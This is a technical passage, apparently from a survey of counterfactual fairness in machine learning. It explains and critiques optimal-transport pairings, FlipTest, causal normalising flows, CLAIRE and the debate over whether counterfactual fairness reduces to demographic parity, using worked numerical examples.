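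This method assumes that there are no hidden common causes, while Rho and colleagues allow for them. It can therefore count a correlation between race and prior convictions as an effect of race when their audit may attribute the same correlation to hidden causes. The classifiers' intervals were at most 4.6 percentage points wide, and for one classifier both ends were 28.8%. But the linear equations fix the pairing within each graph, so the intervals leave out uncertainty about the pairing, which is where the shift and mirror models differ.

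Even the uncertainty about the causal graph depends on which graphs the auditor rules out. In a test on artificial data, a logistic regression changed an average of 20.5% of negative decisions to positive ones (interval 0 to 60%). Requiring the graphs to place the attribute before the other features raised the average to 57.9% (50.0% to 66.7%). Excluding graphs with an arrow from the attribute to one particular feature lowered it to 0.4% (0 to 6.7%). The data were the same each time, so a narrow interval can come from a strong assumption.

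Han, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *CAFE*, likewise average over graphs, weighting each by its probability given the data. They prove that if each feature is a function of its causes plus a background factor, every graph that fits the data gives only one counterfactual, so any remaining uncertainty is about the graph.

A modeller can also train a predictor to be approximately fair under several causal models at once. *Counterfactual Fairness with Graph Uncertainty* credits this approach to Russell and colleagues' *When Worlds Collide* (2017), which adds a penalty for unfairness under a set of hand-built models. The shift and mirror models show why the fairness is only approximate. Moving someone from group 0 to group 1 changes the linear predictor αX + βA by 2α + β in the shift model and by 2α + β − 2αU in the mirror model. Both changes are zero for everyone only if α and β are zero, so a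 linear predictor that is exactly fair under both models must ignore the score.

A penalty allows a compromise. Suppose the best prediction is X − 2A, and the modeller uses α(X − 2A) instead. The added squared error is (1 − α)², and the average squared unfairness is zero in the shift model and 4α² in the mirror model. Minimising

(1 − α)² + λ · 4α²

gives α = 1/(1 + 4λ), where λ is the weight on fairness. With λ = 0.25, the predictor relies on the score half as much as before. Nonlinear predictors have more room. The square (X − 2A)² equals U² in both models and is therefore fair in both, but it cannot tell a person one point above their group's average from a person one point below.

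## Pairing members of different groups by optimal transport

An auditor who can't learn the right pairing from data still has to choose one. One rule that needs no causal model is to pair people with counterparts who resemble them as closely as possible. *Optimal transport* does this by assigning every possible pair a number, called its cost, which is usually higher the more the two records differ. It then finds the pairing of the two groups with the lowest total cost. The name comes from an older problem of how to move a pile of sand into a new shape with the least effort.

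### The cheapest pairing

Suppose group 0 has three members, with test scores of 1, 2 and 4, and group 1 has three, with scores of 3, 5 and 6. There are six ways to pair them. The table gives the total cost of each pairing under three definitions of a pair's cost: the squared difference between the two scores, the absolute difference, and the square root of the absolute difference.

| Counterparts of 1, 2 and 4 | Squared | Absolute | Square root |
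|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 5, 6 | 17 | 7 | 4.56 |
| 3, 6, 5 | 21 | 7 | 4.41 |
| 5, 3, 6 | 21 | 7 | 4.41 |
| 5, 6, 3 | 33 | 9 | 5.00 |
| 6, 3, 5 | 27 | 7 | 4.24 |
| 6, 5, 3 | 35 | 9 | 4.97 |

Minimizing the total squared difference in scores pairs people of the same rank. Minimizing the total absolute difference leaves four pairings tied. Minimizing the total of the square roots of the absolute differences favors one large change over several moderate ones, so the lowest scorer in group 0 is paired with the highest scorer in group 1.

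Real groups are rarely the same size, so one person may need several counterparts. If group 0 had only two members, with scores of 1 and 4, each would carry half of the group's weight, while each member of group 1 would carry a third. Under squared cost, the counterpart of the person who scored 1 would have a score of 3 with probability 2/3 and 5 with probability 1/3.

In general, let x_i be the records of the n members of group 0, x′_j those of the m members of group 1, and c the cost of a pair. Optimal transport chooses non-negative weights π(i, j) that minimise

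Σ_i Σ_j c(x_i, x′_j) · π(i, j)

subject to

Σ_j π(i, j) = 1/n for every i, and Σ_i π(i, j) = 1/m for every j

The constraints ensure that the counterparts of group 0's members have the same distribution as group 1. If A is a root attribute, the true counterfactual records have that distribution too. Many pairings satisfy the constraints, and the solution is a pairing that minimizes the total cost. For a single continuous feature and squared cost, the rank formula F₁⁻¹(F₀(x)) gives the solution.

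### FlipTest

Black and colleagues use optimal transport in FlipTest, a method for auditing models for discrimination. They reason that treating two people differently is weak evidence of discrimination unless the two are similar. For example, an employer who prefers a man with 20 years of experience to a woman with none is probably basing the choice on experience. FlipTest therefore pairs women with men so that the total difference between paired people is small, then checks whether the model decides differently within each pair.

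An exact solution covers only the people in the sample, and another sample could give the same woman a quite different counterpart. Black and colleagues instead train a *generative adversarial network*, which consists of two neural networks with opposed goals. The generator, G, turns a woman's record into one that should pass for a man's. The discriminator, D, learns to give higher values to generated records than to real ones. The generator minimises

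L_G = (1/n) Σ D(G(x)) + (λ/n) Σ c(x, G(x))

The first term rewards realistic records, the second penalises large changes, and λ sets the balance between them. The cost c is the square of the summed absolute differences between features. If the generator reproduces the men's records exactly, the first term doesn't depend on which woman is paired with which record, so minimising the loss minimises the transport cost. In practice, the generator reproduces the records only approximately. When Black and colleagues mapped a group to a statistically identical one, the mapping errors alone changed 315 of 10,000 decisions.

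The *flipset* contains everyone whose counterpart gets a different decision. Let h(x) be 1 if the model hires a person and 0 if it rejects them. The flipset has two parts:

F⁺ = {x : h(x) = 1 and h(G(x)) = 0}

F⁻ = {x : h(x) = 0 and h(G(x)) = 1}

Black and colleagues prove that when two groups of equal size are paired exactly, the two parts are the same size if and only if the model satisfies demographic parity. A hiring model can therefore select men and women at equal rates even though many of them receive different decisions from their counterparts.

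In their hiring test, an algorithm designed to equalise hiring rates produced a model that used only hair length and work experience. The model hired 30% of 10,000 women and 27% of 10,000 men. But it rejected 715 women whose generated male counterparts it hired, and hired 1,215 women whose counterparts it rejected. The 715 tended to have shorter hair and more experience than the average woman. The algorithm had narrowed the gap in hiring rates by rewarding long hair, which helped long-haired men and hurt short-haired women. The generated men can't have been quite like the real ones, however, because the two counts differ by 500, and the gap in hiring rates would make that difference only about 300.

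FlipTest also ranks features by how much they differ between the people in a flipset and their counterparts. Black and colleagues tried this on Chicago arrest records with a risk model they had deliberately biased by giving extra weight to drug arrests. The model marked 3,683 black people as high-risk, but marked the white counterparts of 1,290 of them as low-risk. Only four black people were marked low-risk while their white counterparts were marked high-risk. The ranking correctly put drug arrests first.

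Black and colleagues describe a flipset as a starting point for further investigation, since a person in it is not necessarily a victim of discrimination. They do not claim that FlipTest shows a causal link between the attribute and the decision. In one of their invented datasets, members of one group average three prior arrests and members of the other average one. The pairing matches people with one arrest in the second group to people with two, three or four in the first. FlipTest then flags 2,572 of the first group's 10,000 members and nobody in the other direction. Whether that is a fault in the model depends on whether arrests are a good reason to consider someone risky. If they are, Black and colleagues say, it makes more sense to compare people with similar numbers of arrests.

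Black and colleagues trained a classifier on law school data to predict whether a student would finish the first year in the top half of the class. They then generated white counterparts for black students in two ways. The prediction changed for 811 students when they used the causal model of Kusner and colleagues, and for 835 when they used optimal transport. They conclude that FlipTest, their transport method, can give nearly identical results without a causal model.

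This evidence is weaker than it looks because the classifier placed no black students in the top half, so both numbers only count the white counterparts it placed there. Two methods that generate the same collection of white records would produce the same number even if they assigned those records to different students. The methods also differed in how far they moved students. Among those whose prediction changed, transport raised the entrance exam score by an average of 1.43 standard deviations and the causal model by 1.88.

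*On the Cause of Unfairness* uses the same kind of network to change the sensitive attribute in training records. It too explains that it uses "counterfactual" in the everyday sense and does not belong to causal inference.

### When transport finds the causal counterfactual

De Lara and colleagues asked when optimal transport gives the same pairing as a causal model. They treat both methods as ways of choosing a pairing, so the results can be compared directly. In one example, which uses the body measurements of 247 men and 260 women, Bob is 190 cm tall and weighs 80 kg. Flipping his sex would produce a woman with the same measurements, whereas transport pairs him with a woman of 177 cm and 59 kg, who is still tall and slim for her group. Converting height and weight separately by rank would work less well, because the resulting combinations would not match those of real women.

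The main theorem uses squared distance as the transport cost. It assumes that A is a root attribute, that each record fits only one value of the background factors, and that the features are continuous with finite variance. Under these assumptions, if the causal map from actual to counterfactual records is the gradient of a convex function, optimal transport finds exactly that map. The proof relies on an older result that only one gradient of a convex function can turn one such distribution into another, and that this map minimizes the transport cost. Because the causal map turns group 0's distribution into group 1's, it must be the minimizing map whenever it is such a gradient.

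For one feature, a map is the gradient of a convex function if it never decreases. For two features, such as schooling and income, the map's effects must also be symmetric. If an extra unit of schooling, with income fixed, adds some amount to the counterpart's income, then an extra unit of income, with schooling fixed, must add the same amount to the counterpart's schooling. A small change in a record also cannot move the counterpart in the opposite direction.

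Linear additive models pass this test. In the applicant example, moving from group 0 to group 1 adds two years of schooling and 7 thousand of income for everyone, so the causal map is

x′ = x + v, with v = (2, 7)

This is the gradient of the convex function |x|²/2 + v·x. Transport therefore gives our applicant, who has 13 years of schooling and an income of 32 thousand, the correct 15 years and 39 thousand. But transport is unnecessary in this case, where the theorem is easiest to apply, because, as De Lara and colleagues point out, someone who knew that the model had this form could find v by subtracting the groups' averages.

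De Lara and colleagues also give an example in which the causal map fails the test:

X₁ = U₁

X₂ = A·X₁² + U₂

Changing A from 0 to 1 leaves X₁ unchanged and adds X₁² to X₂, so the causal map sends (x₁, x₂) to (x₁, x₂ + x₁²). The counterpart's X₂ changes with x₁ at a rate of 2x₁, but its X₁ does not depend on x₂. Because these two effects differ, the map is not the gradient of a function, and optimal transport gives a different map.

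An example with two people shows why. One has the record (1, 0) and the causal counterpart (1, 1), at a squared distance of 1. The other has the record (2, −1) and the causal counterpart (2, 3), at a squared distance of 16. If they exchange counterparts, the squared distances become 10 and 5, and the total falls from 17 to 15. The pairing with the smaller total changes X₁ for both people, even though A does not influence X₁. If X₁ measured age, these applicants would have counterparts of a different age.

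### Units of measurement

The applicant example also fails the test if we add an interaction. Suppose, as in an earlier variation, that each year of schooling beyond 12 pays an extra thousand in group 1, and that U_E and U_I are normal with standard deviations of 2 and 3. For members of group 0, the causal map is then

E′ = E + 2

I′ = I + E − 3

With income fixed, an extra year of schooling raises the counterpart's income by a thousand, but extra income doesn't raise the counterpart's schooling. A member of group 0 with 14 years of schooling and an income of 29 thousand should have a counterpart with 16 years and 40 thousand.

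For normal distributions, the transport map under squared cost has an explicit formula:

x′ = μ₁ + M(x − μ₀)

Here μ₀ and μ₁ are the groups' average records, and M is the symmetric positive-definite matrix that satisfies MΣ₀M = Σ₁, where Σ₀ and Σ₁ are the groups' covariance matrices. Because M is symmetric, the map gives any two features equal effects on each other, even when their causal effects differ. The symmetry also makes the pairing depend on the units, because a feature measured in smaller units has larger numbers and counts for more in the transport cost.

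| How the cost measures the features | Counterpart's schooling | Counterpart's income |
|---|---|---|
| Schooling given overwhelming weight | 16.0 | 40.0 |
| Each divided by its standard deviation in group 0 | 15.7 | 38.9 |
| Years and thousands | 15.5 | 38.2 |
| Years and single units of currency | 15.5 | 38.0 |

All four versions reproduce group 1's distribution exactly, so the data provide no basis for choosing among them. An auditor who switched from thousands to single units would unintentionally change the person's counterfactual. In a linear additive model the units make no difference, because the optimal map adds the same amounts to everyone's record in any units.

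Black and colleagues scaled the features in their hiring test to the same variance. In the law school comparison they left exam scores and grade averages in their original units, as Kusner and colleagues had. Scaling is a common default, but the pairing still depends on which features the auditor includes. If an auditor adds a feature that almost duplicates income, such as last year's income, differences in income will count roughly twice. De Lara and colleagues acknowledge that no quantitative rule exists for choosing a pairing, and that intuition and feasibility have to guide the choice. They reply that causal modellers also have to guess, and that a wrong causal model can produce impossible records. For example, a linear causal model of the law school data gave some students grade averages above the maximum of 4.0.

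De Lara and colleagues also used the pairs to train predictors, adding a penalty for the squared difference between the predictions for a person and for their counterpart. On the law school data, this reduced unfairness almost exactly as much when measured with the linear causal model as when measured with transport. This agrees with their theorem, which covers linear models, but it does not show that the linear model describes law students correctly.

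### Moving features in causal order

Transport gave the right answer in the table when schooling had overwhelming weight, because it then matched people by schooling first and matched incomes only among people with the same schooling. This order follows the causal graph, so a modeller who knows the graph can impose the order directly instead of relying on the weights.

*Fair Data Adaptation with Quantile Preservation* (Plečko and Meinshausen, 2019) does this to clean training data. In its example, a lender predicts repayment from education and salary. The method replaces each woman's education, then her salary, with the value at the same rank among men, using the feature-by-feature rank formulas described earlier.

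A version of the random forest, a method that combines many decision trees, estimates these ranks from the data. The lender can then replace every woman's record with the one she would have had as a man and train any classifier on the resulting data.

The method assumes that people keep their rank at each step. Plečko and Meinshausen say that nobody can test this assumption, even in principle, but they prove that part of the result does not depend on it. If sex is a root attribute and every feature has been adapted, the predictions satisfy demographic parity whether or not people would have kept their ranks. Counterfactual fairness still requires the assumption to be true. One reason they give for the assumption is that it would be hard to call the counterfactual world fair if very successful people lost their high rank in it. That may be a good reason to treat people as if they kept their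 rank, but it is not evidence that they would have kept it.

The user can also mark a feature as resolving, so that everyone keeps their actual value of it. This can allow sex to influence the predictions again. Suppose sex affects both a resolving feature R and a feature X, and the outcome depends only on X. The method removes the influence of sex from X, but the recorded outcomes still reflect it. A model trained on those outcomes will use R as a proxy for sex, although R has no effect on the outcome. Plečko and Meinshausen therefore recommend adapting the outcomes as well.

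Categorical features require another choice of cost. Suppose a company has three job grades. Group 0 has 50%, 30% and 20% of its members in grades 1, 2 and 3, and group 1 has 30%, 30% and 40%. If the cost is the squared number of grades moved, the optimal plan moves 20% of group 0 from grade 1 to grade 2 and another 20% from grade 2 to grade 3. Plečko and Meinshausen give every change of category the same cost when the categories have no natural order. Under that rule, the optimal plan moves 20% of group 0 directly from grade 1 to grade 3 and leaves everyone else in place. A group 0 employee in grade 2 has a two-in-three chance of being moved to grade 3 under the first plan and no chance under the second.

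*Sequential Conditional Transport on Probabilistic Graphs for Interpretable Counterfactual Fairness* (Fernandes Machado, Charpentier and Gallic, 2024) connects this approach to optimal transport. Its method, *sequential transport*, goes through the graph in causal order and solves a one-dimensional transport problem for each feature, given the values of its direct causes. For example, to estimate the distribution of income at a particular level of schooling, it gives more weight to people whose schooling is close to that level. The estimates become less reliable when a feature has more direct causes.

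The method changes one feature at a time, so it can show which features account for a change in a score. In a simulated example, a member of group 0 has a predicted probability of 18.24%.

| Step | If X₁ influences X₂ | If X₂ influences X₁ |
|---|---|---|
| Change only the attribute | −10.66 | −10.66 |
| Move the feature that comes first | +15.63 | +14.51 |
| Move the other feature | +38.18 | +34.24 |
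| Total change, in percentage points | +43.15 | +38.09 |

The first row shows the result of a flip test, which suggests that being in group 1 would hurt this person. The full counterfactual instead raises the probability, to 61.40% under one graph and 56.34% under the other. Transport without a graph gives 56.5%.

Fernandes Machado and colleagues also compared three methods on the law school data. They estimated how much the predicted probability of an above-median first-year grade would rise, on average, if black students were white. For a model that used race, the estimated increase was 0.381 with fair data adaptation, 0.373 with ordinary transport and 0.372 with sequential transport. For a model that did not use race, the estimates were 0.192, 0.182 and 0.182, respectively.

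The three methods were almost certain to give similar averages, because the average rise in the prediction does not depend on how individuals are paired. If the counterparts of group 0 have the distribution of group 1, the average rise equals the gap between the two groups' average predictions.

Any differences between the methods come from errors in estimating the distributions. Comparing the methods would require looking at individual students, and nobody knows their true counterfactual records.

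### The dispute over demographic parity

If everyone gets the same prediction as their counterpart, and the counterparts of group 0 have the distribution of group 1, both groups must have the same distribution of predictions. Fairness under any such pairing therefore implies demographic parity. De Lara and colleagues also prove, as a warning, that every classifier that satisfies demographic parity is counterfactually fair under some pairing.

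Suppose a lender approves the half of group 0 with the highest incomes and the half of group 1 with the lowest. The approval rates are equal, so an auditor can pair everyone with a counterpart in the other group who got the same decision. A company could use such a pairing to defend a model that treats many people badly, which is why De Lara and colleagues say that anyone who uses a pairing must be able to justify it. Choosing the cost function and the units before looking at the model's decisions would also help.

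Rosenblatt and Witter (2022), in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity*, use a similar construction to argue that the causal criterion adds little. Take any predictor Ŷ′ that satisfies demographic parity, and treat its prediction as the person's background factor:

u = Ŷ′(x, a)

Ŷ(u) = u

Parity makes u independent of A, as a background factor should be when A is a root attribute. Changing A while keeping u fixed leaves the prediction unchanged, so Ŷ is counterfactually fair. Counterfactual fairness also provably implies parity, so Rosenblatt and Witter call the two criteria basically equivalent.

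They recommend simpler methods that preserve the order of people within each group. One takes a person's predicted or recorded outcome y and computes

ŷ = μ + σ(y − μ_a)/σ_a

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation for everyone, and μ_a and σ_a are those for the person's group. On several datasets, two simple methods beat the three that they attribute to Kusner and colleagues. But they judged fairness largely by whether the results were statistically independent of group. A method built to achieve parity should do well on such a test, and the result does not show whether individuals would have received the same predictions in the other group.

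Silva's main objection in the 2024 note against this paper is that calling a number a background factor does not make it one. In the lending example, the construction treats the decision "approved" as a fixed fact about a person in group 0 with a high income. But the lender would have rejected that person in group 1 if their income had still been high.

Silva's counterexample has the same form as the earlier test-score models, with an unknown correlation ρ between a person's values in the two groups. The predictor is the standardised feature

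Ŷ = (X − μ_A)/σ_A

where μ_A and σ_A are the mean and standard deviation of X in the person's group. Its distribution is the same in both groups for every ρ, so it always satisfies demographic parity. But if ρ is 0.8, someone with a prediction of 1 would have had a prediction in the other group that averages 0.8 and has a standard deviation of 0.6. The predictor is counterfactually fair only if ρ is 1.

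The two sides disagree less about the mathematics than their papers' titles suggest. Rosenblatt and Witter accept that parity does not guarantee counterfactual fairness once someone has specified a causal model, but they say they start from a predictor alone and can build a causal model of their choice. Silva accepts that parity can imply counterfactual fairness under strong causal assumptions, for example when A shifts everyone's X by the same amount and the predictor is linear. But the reason for asking a counterfactual question was to learn how the lender would have treated a particular applicant, and Silva is right that an auditor cannot learn this from a causal model chosen to suit the predictor.

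Counterfactual fairness implies parity more reliably, but also only under certain conditions. Kusner and colleagues noted in an appendix to their original paper that a predictor based on background factors satisfies parity if the record determines those factors. The record does not determine them in the earlier degree example, and the employer's reports of the average U have different distributions in the two groups.

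When the implication does hold, an auditor can reject counterfactual fairness without knowing any equations. *Revisiting the Berkeley Admissions data* (2025) proves it for the Berkeley case, assuming no hidden common causes, and points out that a valid test of parity is then also a valid test of counterfactual fairness. Berkeley admitted a much smaller share of women than of men, so its admissions fail both. This result applies only to the version of the criterion that recomputes an applicant's choice of department. Silva notes that path-specific versions have no simple connection to parity, and Berkeley's admissions could satisfy a version that keeps the department fixed, even with these unequal rates.

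## Neural networks that generate counterfactual records

Transport and rank formulas can convert a few columns of numbers. Researchers train neural networks to generate counterfactuals for more complex data, such as X-rays for auditing diagnostic software, or lenders' files with dozens of features that influence one another in ways no short equation describes. Most of these networks still carry out Pearl's steps of abduction, action and prediction, with learned functions in place of handwritten equations.

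### Networks that follow a causal graph

Pawlowski, Castro and Glocker (2020), in *Deep Structural Causal Models for Tractable Counterfactual Inference*, keep the causal graph and learn each equation as a neural network that takes a feature's causes and its background factor as inputs. Poinsot, Leite and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Structural Causal Models through Deep Generative Models*, review such models, which can be used to answer counterfactual questions when the modeller already knows the causal structure. The hard step is abduction, which means inferring the background factors behind a given record, because a network that computes features from those factors cannot automatically be run in reverse.

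One solution is a *normalising flow*, a network that can run in both directions. *Learning Causal Normalizing Flows from Incomplete Data via Observed-Data Likelihood* (2026) uses a simple version, which shifts and rescales each feature x:

u = μ + exp(s) · x

The network computes μ and s from the causes of x. Training makes u follow a standard normal distribution by maximising

log p(x) = log p(u) + s

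The first term alone would reward a network for squeezing every u towards zero, the most probable value. The second term penalises this because squeezing requires a very negative s.

If U_I is normal with a standard deviation of 3 in the applicant example, a perfectly trained flow computes u = (I − 5 − 2E − 3A)/3. The applicant has 13 years of schooling and an income of 32 thousand, so u is 1/3. The program then solves the same formula for income with A = 1 and E = 15, which gives 38 + 3 · (1/3) = 39 thousand. The answer is the same as before, although u expresses the background factor in units of three thousand instead of one thousand.

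Flows are expensive for images, because every step operates on all the pixels. For images, Pawlowski and colleagues use an *autoencoder*. Its encoder compresses the image and its causes into a short code z, and its decoder turns the code and the causes back into an image. The encoder approximates abduction. If μ(z, a) is the decoded image, the counterfactual image in their experiments is

x′ = x + μ(z, a′) − μ(z, a)

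The program adds the difference between two decoded images to the original, so fine details that the code leaves out survive.

One test used handwritten digits in which thicker strokes were also brighter. The researchers had written the rule linking thickness to brightness, so they knew the true counterfactuals. They increased the thickness by 2 units and measured the average error per pixel for three models.

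| Arrows in the model | Error |
|---|---|
| None into the image | 41.6 |
| From thickness and brightness to the image | 31.8 |
| The same, and from thickness to brightness | 17.6 |

The model without arrows returned the image unchanged, as a flip does. The second model thickened the strokes but kept the old brightness, even though thickness affects brightness. This second model still fitted the data better than the correct model by the usual measure, a lower bound on the log-likelihood (−5,526 against −5,693, where higher is better). Choosing between those two models by that measure would therefore have selected the one with the worse counterfactuals.

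Pawlowski and colleagues also trained a model on brain scans from the UK Biobank, a large health study. Raising a person's age in the model enlarged the brain's fluid-filled cavities and shrank the brain as a whole, while changing their sex had smaller, more diffuse effects. They suggest that a second scan some years later could serve as an approximate counterfactual for age; a later scan could not do this for sex.

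### One flow for the whole record

If each feature has its own network, errors in one network can spread to the features downstream. In *Causal normalizing flows* (2023), Javaloy, Sánchez-Martín and Valera therefore train a single flow on the whole record. They assume independent background factors, no feedback loops and invertible, differentiable equations. The modeller must supply at least a causal order. If the modeller also supplies the full graph, the program removes connections between features that the graph does not link.

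To compute a counterfactual, the program takes three steps:

1. It runs the actual record through the flow to get the background factors.
2. It changes A in the record, leaves everything else alone, runs the result through the flow and keeps only the background factor of A.
3. It combines this with the other background factors from step 1 and runs the flow backwards.

The record in step 2 is the flipped record. A correct flow assigns it background factors of −1 for schooling and −2 for income (in the units of the original equations), and the program replaces these with the applicant's own factors.

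In a simulation with nine features, Javaloy and colleagues compared their flow, which was given the causal graph, with an earlier flow that was given only the causal order of the features. The two fitted the data equally well, but the counterfactual error was 0.01 for their flow and 0.08 for the earlier one. Majumdar and colleagues built on the method to compute path-specific counterfactuals for loan terms.

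A flow needs continuous features, so yes-or-no features are a difficulty. Javaloy and colleagues add a random number ε between 0 and 1 to each discrete feature, and treat the recorded value as the integer part of the sum. In the earlier example, 30% of group 0 and 70% of group 1 have degrees. If 0 stands for no degree, a non-graduate in group 0 is at the percentile 0.7ε. The same percentile of group 1 belongs to a non-graduate if 0.7ε is below 0.3 and to a graduate otherwise. The chance of a degree is 4/7, as in the original calculation, but each run returns a yes or no that depends on ε.

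*Diffusion models* generate an image by starting from random noise and removing it in many small steps. Some can also run in reverse, turning an image into the noise that would generate it. *Diffusion Counterfactual Generation with Semantic Abduction* (2025) writes the counterfactual as f(f⁻¹(x, a), a′), which means inverting the image x given its actual attributes a, then regenerating it with the new attributes a′. *Counterfactual Identifiability via Dynamic Optimal Transport* objects that many deep models of this kind lack proof that the data determine their counterfactuals, because invertibility alone does not rule out rotations of the background factors.

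DECAF, a program from 2021, also follows a causal graph. It trains a generator for each feature, deletes the arrows that the user considers unfair, and produces a synthetic dataset from random noise. A lender could train a model on this dataset, but none of its records is the counterfactual of a particular applicant, because DECAF performs no abduction.

### CLAIRE: a penalty in place of a graph

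In *Learning for Counterfactual Fairness from Observational Data*, Ma, Zhang and Guo (2023) try to replace the causal graph with two general assumptions: that the sensitive attribute has no causes, and that the relation between the outcome and its direct causes is the same in every group. They accept that counterfactual fairness is impossible in principle without any causal model.

Their method, CLAIRE, begins with a *variational autoencoder*, whose encoder outputs a probability distribution over codes instead of a single code. The encoder receives a person's features X and outcome Y, but not the sensitive attribute. The decoder receives the code H together with A and tries to reconstruct X and Y. The basic loss is

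L_r = E[−log p(X, Y | H, A)] + KL(q(H | X, Y) ‖ p(H))

The first term measures the reconstruction error. The second measures how far the encoder's distribution q departs from a fixed one, usually a standard normal. To remove information about A from the code, CLAIRE adds a penalty:

L_r + α · average of MMD(P(H | a), P(H | a′)) over all pairs of groups

Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) measures the distance between two distributions. In another version, a second network learns to predict A from the code, and the encoder learns to make those predictions inaccurate.

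After training, the program draws 20 codes for each person, decodes each one with A changed from the person's actual value, and averages the results to produce the person's counterfactual. But if a record leaves some doubt about the background factors, the average can be a record that nobody could have, such as one with four sevenths of a degree.

CLAIRE then trains a second pair of networks to make the predictions. One turns the features into a representation Φ(X), and the other, g, turns the representation into a prediction. Their loss is

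average over groups of [R_a + λ‖∇_w R_a(w · g(Φ(X)))‖²] + β · d(Φ(X), Φ(X′))

R_a is the prediction error in group a, X′ is the generated counterfactual, and w is a multiplier fixed at 1. The gradient term is positive when multiplying all of a group's predictions by a number slightly above or below 1 would reduce the group's error. Ma and colleagues include it to discourage the use of features that predict the outcome differently in different groups. Their example is the type of car a person buys, which is a consequence of the outcome, salary.

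The last term makes the representations of a person and their counterfactual similar. The distance d is the cosine distance, which ignores the length of the vectors. For example, (1, 1) and (2, 2) are at distance zero, but g could still give different predictions for them.

The assumption of a stable relation also fails in the applicant example. Among people with 13 years of schooling, members of group 0 earn 31 thousand on average and members of group 1 earn 34 thousand, because employers pay the two groups differently. This is direct discrimination in the outcome, which is exactly when an auditor would want the method to work.

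### What a wrong graph costs

Ma and colleagues tested CLAIRE on data from 20,412 law students, with race as the sensitive attribute. To measure unfairness, they compared the distributions of predictions for students' records with race set to different values. They used the Wasserstein distance, which is the smallest average distance that one distribution must be moved to match another.

| Predictor | Root-mean-square error | Wasserstein distance |
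|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0.952 | 0.000 |
| All features, including race | 0.896 | 65.656 |
| Unaware | 0.909 | 10.093 |
| Inferred background factors | 0.932 | 0.019 |
| CLAIRE with MMD | 0.909 | 0.019 |
| CLAIRE with an adversary | 0.910 | 0.018 |

The largest distances seem too big to be in grade points, since even a constant prediction is off by less than one point on average. Only the comparison between rows is therefore informative. CLAIRE was as accurate as the unaware predictor and as fair as the predictor that had the causal model. On census data, the predictor based on background factors was 74.5% accurate, no better than a constant prediction, while CLAIRE reached about 78% at a similar level of fairness.

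A test on artificial data shows the harm a wrong graph can do. In the true model, A influences a feature X₁, which influences the outcome Y, which in turn influences X₂. Salary and cars would fit this pattern. The wrong model reverses the last arrow and treats X₂ as a cause of salary that A does not influence. If every effect has size 1, moving a person from group 0 to group 1 changes the linear prediction w₁X₁ + w₂X₂ + w_A A by

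w₁ + w₂ + w_A

but a modeller with the wrong graph calculates w₁ + w_A. Training then places no limit on w₂, and the predictor can use the car freely.

Using the wrong graph raised the Wasserstein distance from 3.07 to 3.79 for the predictor based on background factors, and from 3.32 to 3.84 for a predictor trained with a fairness penalty. The first predictor's error fell from 1.34 to 1.30, so a modeller who compared the graphs by accuracy would have chosen the wrong one. CLAIRE, which uses no graph, had a distance of 2.63 with MMD and 2.58 with an adversary.

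A second wrong graph left out the arrow from A to X₁. Between the largest group and one that made up 5% of the data, the first predictor's distance rose from 2.55 to 3.62, while the corresponding distances for CLAIRE were 2.52 and 2.49. These distances are well above zero even with the correct graph, so none of the methods produced a counterfactually fair predictor.

### An encoder that never receives the attribute

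Abduction requires a person's group as well as their features, because 14 years of schooling implies U_E = 2 in group 0 but U_E = 0 in group 1. CLAIRE's encoder, however, receives only the features and the outcome.

Suppose some record occurs in both groups and the decoder reconstructs every record exactly. The encoder cannot distinguish the groups, so it assigns the same codes to everyone with this record. The decoder must then return the record from any of these codes, whether A = 0 or A = 1, because members of both groups have it. The generated counterfactual is therefore just the flipped record, with nothing changed except A. Our applicant's 13 years of schooling and 32 thousand of income also occur in group 1, so exact reconstruction would leave both unchanged.

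The independence penalty counters this by making the encoder discard information. But a code with no information about the person is also independent of A, and the decoder can only produce an average member of the other group from it.

The shift model, X = 2A + U, shows what happens between these extremes. Let the encoder add noise with variance v to the score, so H = X + noise. Consider a person with A = 0 and X = 1. With A set to 1, the decoder that minimises squared error returns on average

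2 − 1/(1 + v)

Without noise, the answer is 1, the flipped score. As the noise grows, it approaches 2, the average of group 1. The correct answer is 3, which no amount of noise produces. An encoder that also received A could compute H = X − 2A, which equals U and is independent of A, and the decoder would then return 3.

The problem is less severe when other features reveal the group, because the encoder can then infer A from them. An encoder that receives A can still be wrong. It could compute U in group 0 and −U in group 1, a code that is also independent of A but gives the counterfactuals of the mirror model. Independence is therefore necessary for a correct code when A is a root attribute, but not sufficient.

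Grari, Lamprier and Detyniecki made a related criticism in *Adversarial Learning for Counterfactual Fairness* (2020), before CLAIRE appeared. They write that leaving A out of the encoder amounts to assuming that U and A are independent given the features and the outcome, which is "usually wrong". But they found that leaving A out often helped remove traces of it from the code. They measured dependence by the strongest correlation between any transformation of the code and any transformation of A, from 0 (independent) to 1. With an adversarial penalty, leaving A out lowered this measure from 0.55 to 0.18 in census data and from 0.27 to 0.17 in COMPAS data, but raised it slightly in their artificial data, from 0.42 to 0.45. By the argument above, a lower number does not imply better counterfactuals.

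Xu, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Disentangled Representation with Causal Constraints for Counterfactual Fairness*, also encode the features without A. Their method needs only a small graph of concepts, with arrows such as one from intelligence to career, instead of a graph of every feature. They prove that predictions from the code are counterfactually fair, assuming a graph in which the code causes the features and A does not influence the code. But the program computes the code from features that A does influence, so unless training removes that influence completely, the code still depends on A and the proof does not apply.

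### Tests that assume the answer

CLAIRE needs no causal model to make predictions, but its evaluation does. For the law students, Ma and colleagues assume that Kusner and colleagues' Level 2 model is correct and generate the reference counterfactuals from it. That model includes an unrecorded variable, "knowledge". CLAIRE's small Wasserstein distance is evidence of fairness only to the extent that the model is right. The figures also describe the final predictor, not the generated records. If the distributions pool all students, they could match even though individual students would have received different predictions.

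The evaluation is more circular in an experiment by Javaloy and colleagues. They fitted a flow to German credit data with sex as the sensitive attribute, then trained a classifier on the background factors that the flow inferred, leaving out the one for sex. The classifier's unfairness was 0.00, compared with 2.78 for an unaware classifier of the same type. But they measured unfairness with counterfactuals from the same flow, which keeps those background factors fixed by construction, so the classifier would have scored zero even if all of its counterfactuals had been wrong.

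Grari and colleagues show how inaccurate such measurements can be. They invented a car insurer whose customers have five hidden traits, including aggressiveness and inattention, and used age as the sensitive attribute. Because they wrote the equations, they could measure unfairness on the true counterfactuals as well as on inferred ones. The table shows three predictors trained to be fair, each using counterfactuals from a different autoencoder.

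| Penalty in the autoencoder | Unfairness on inferred counterfactuals | Unfairness on true counterfactuals |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0757 | 0.1327 |
| MMD | 0.0893 | 0.1557 |
| Adversarial | 0.0001 | 0.0014 |

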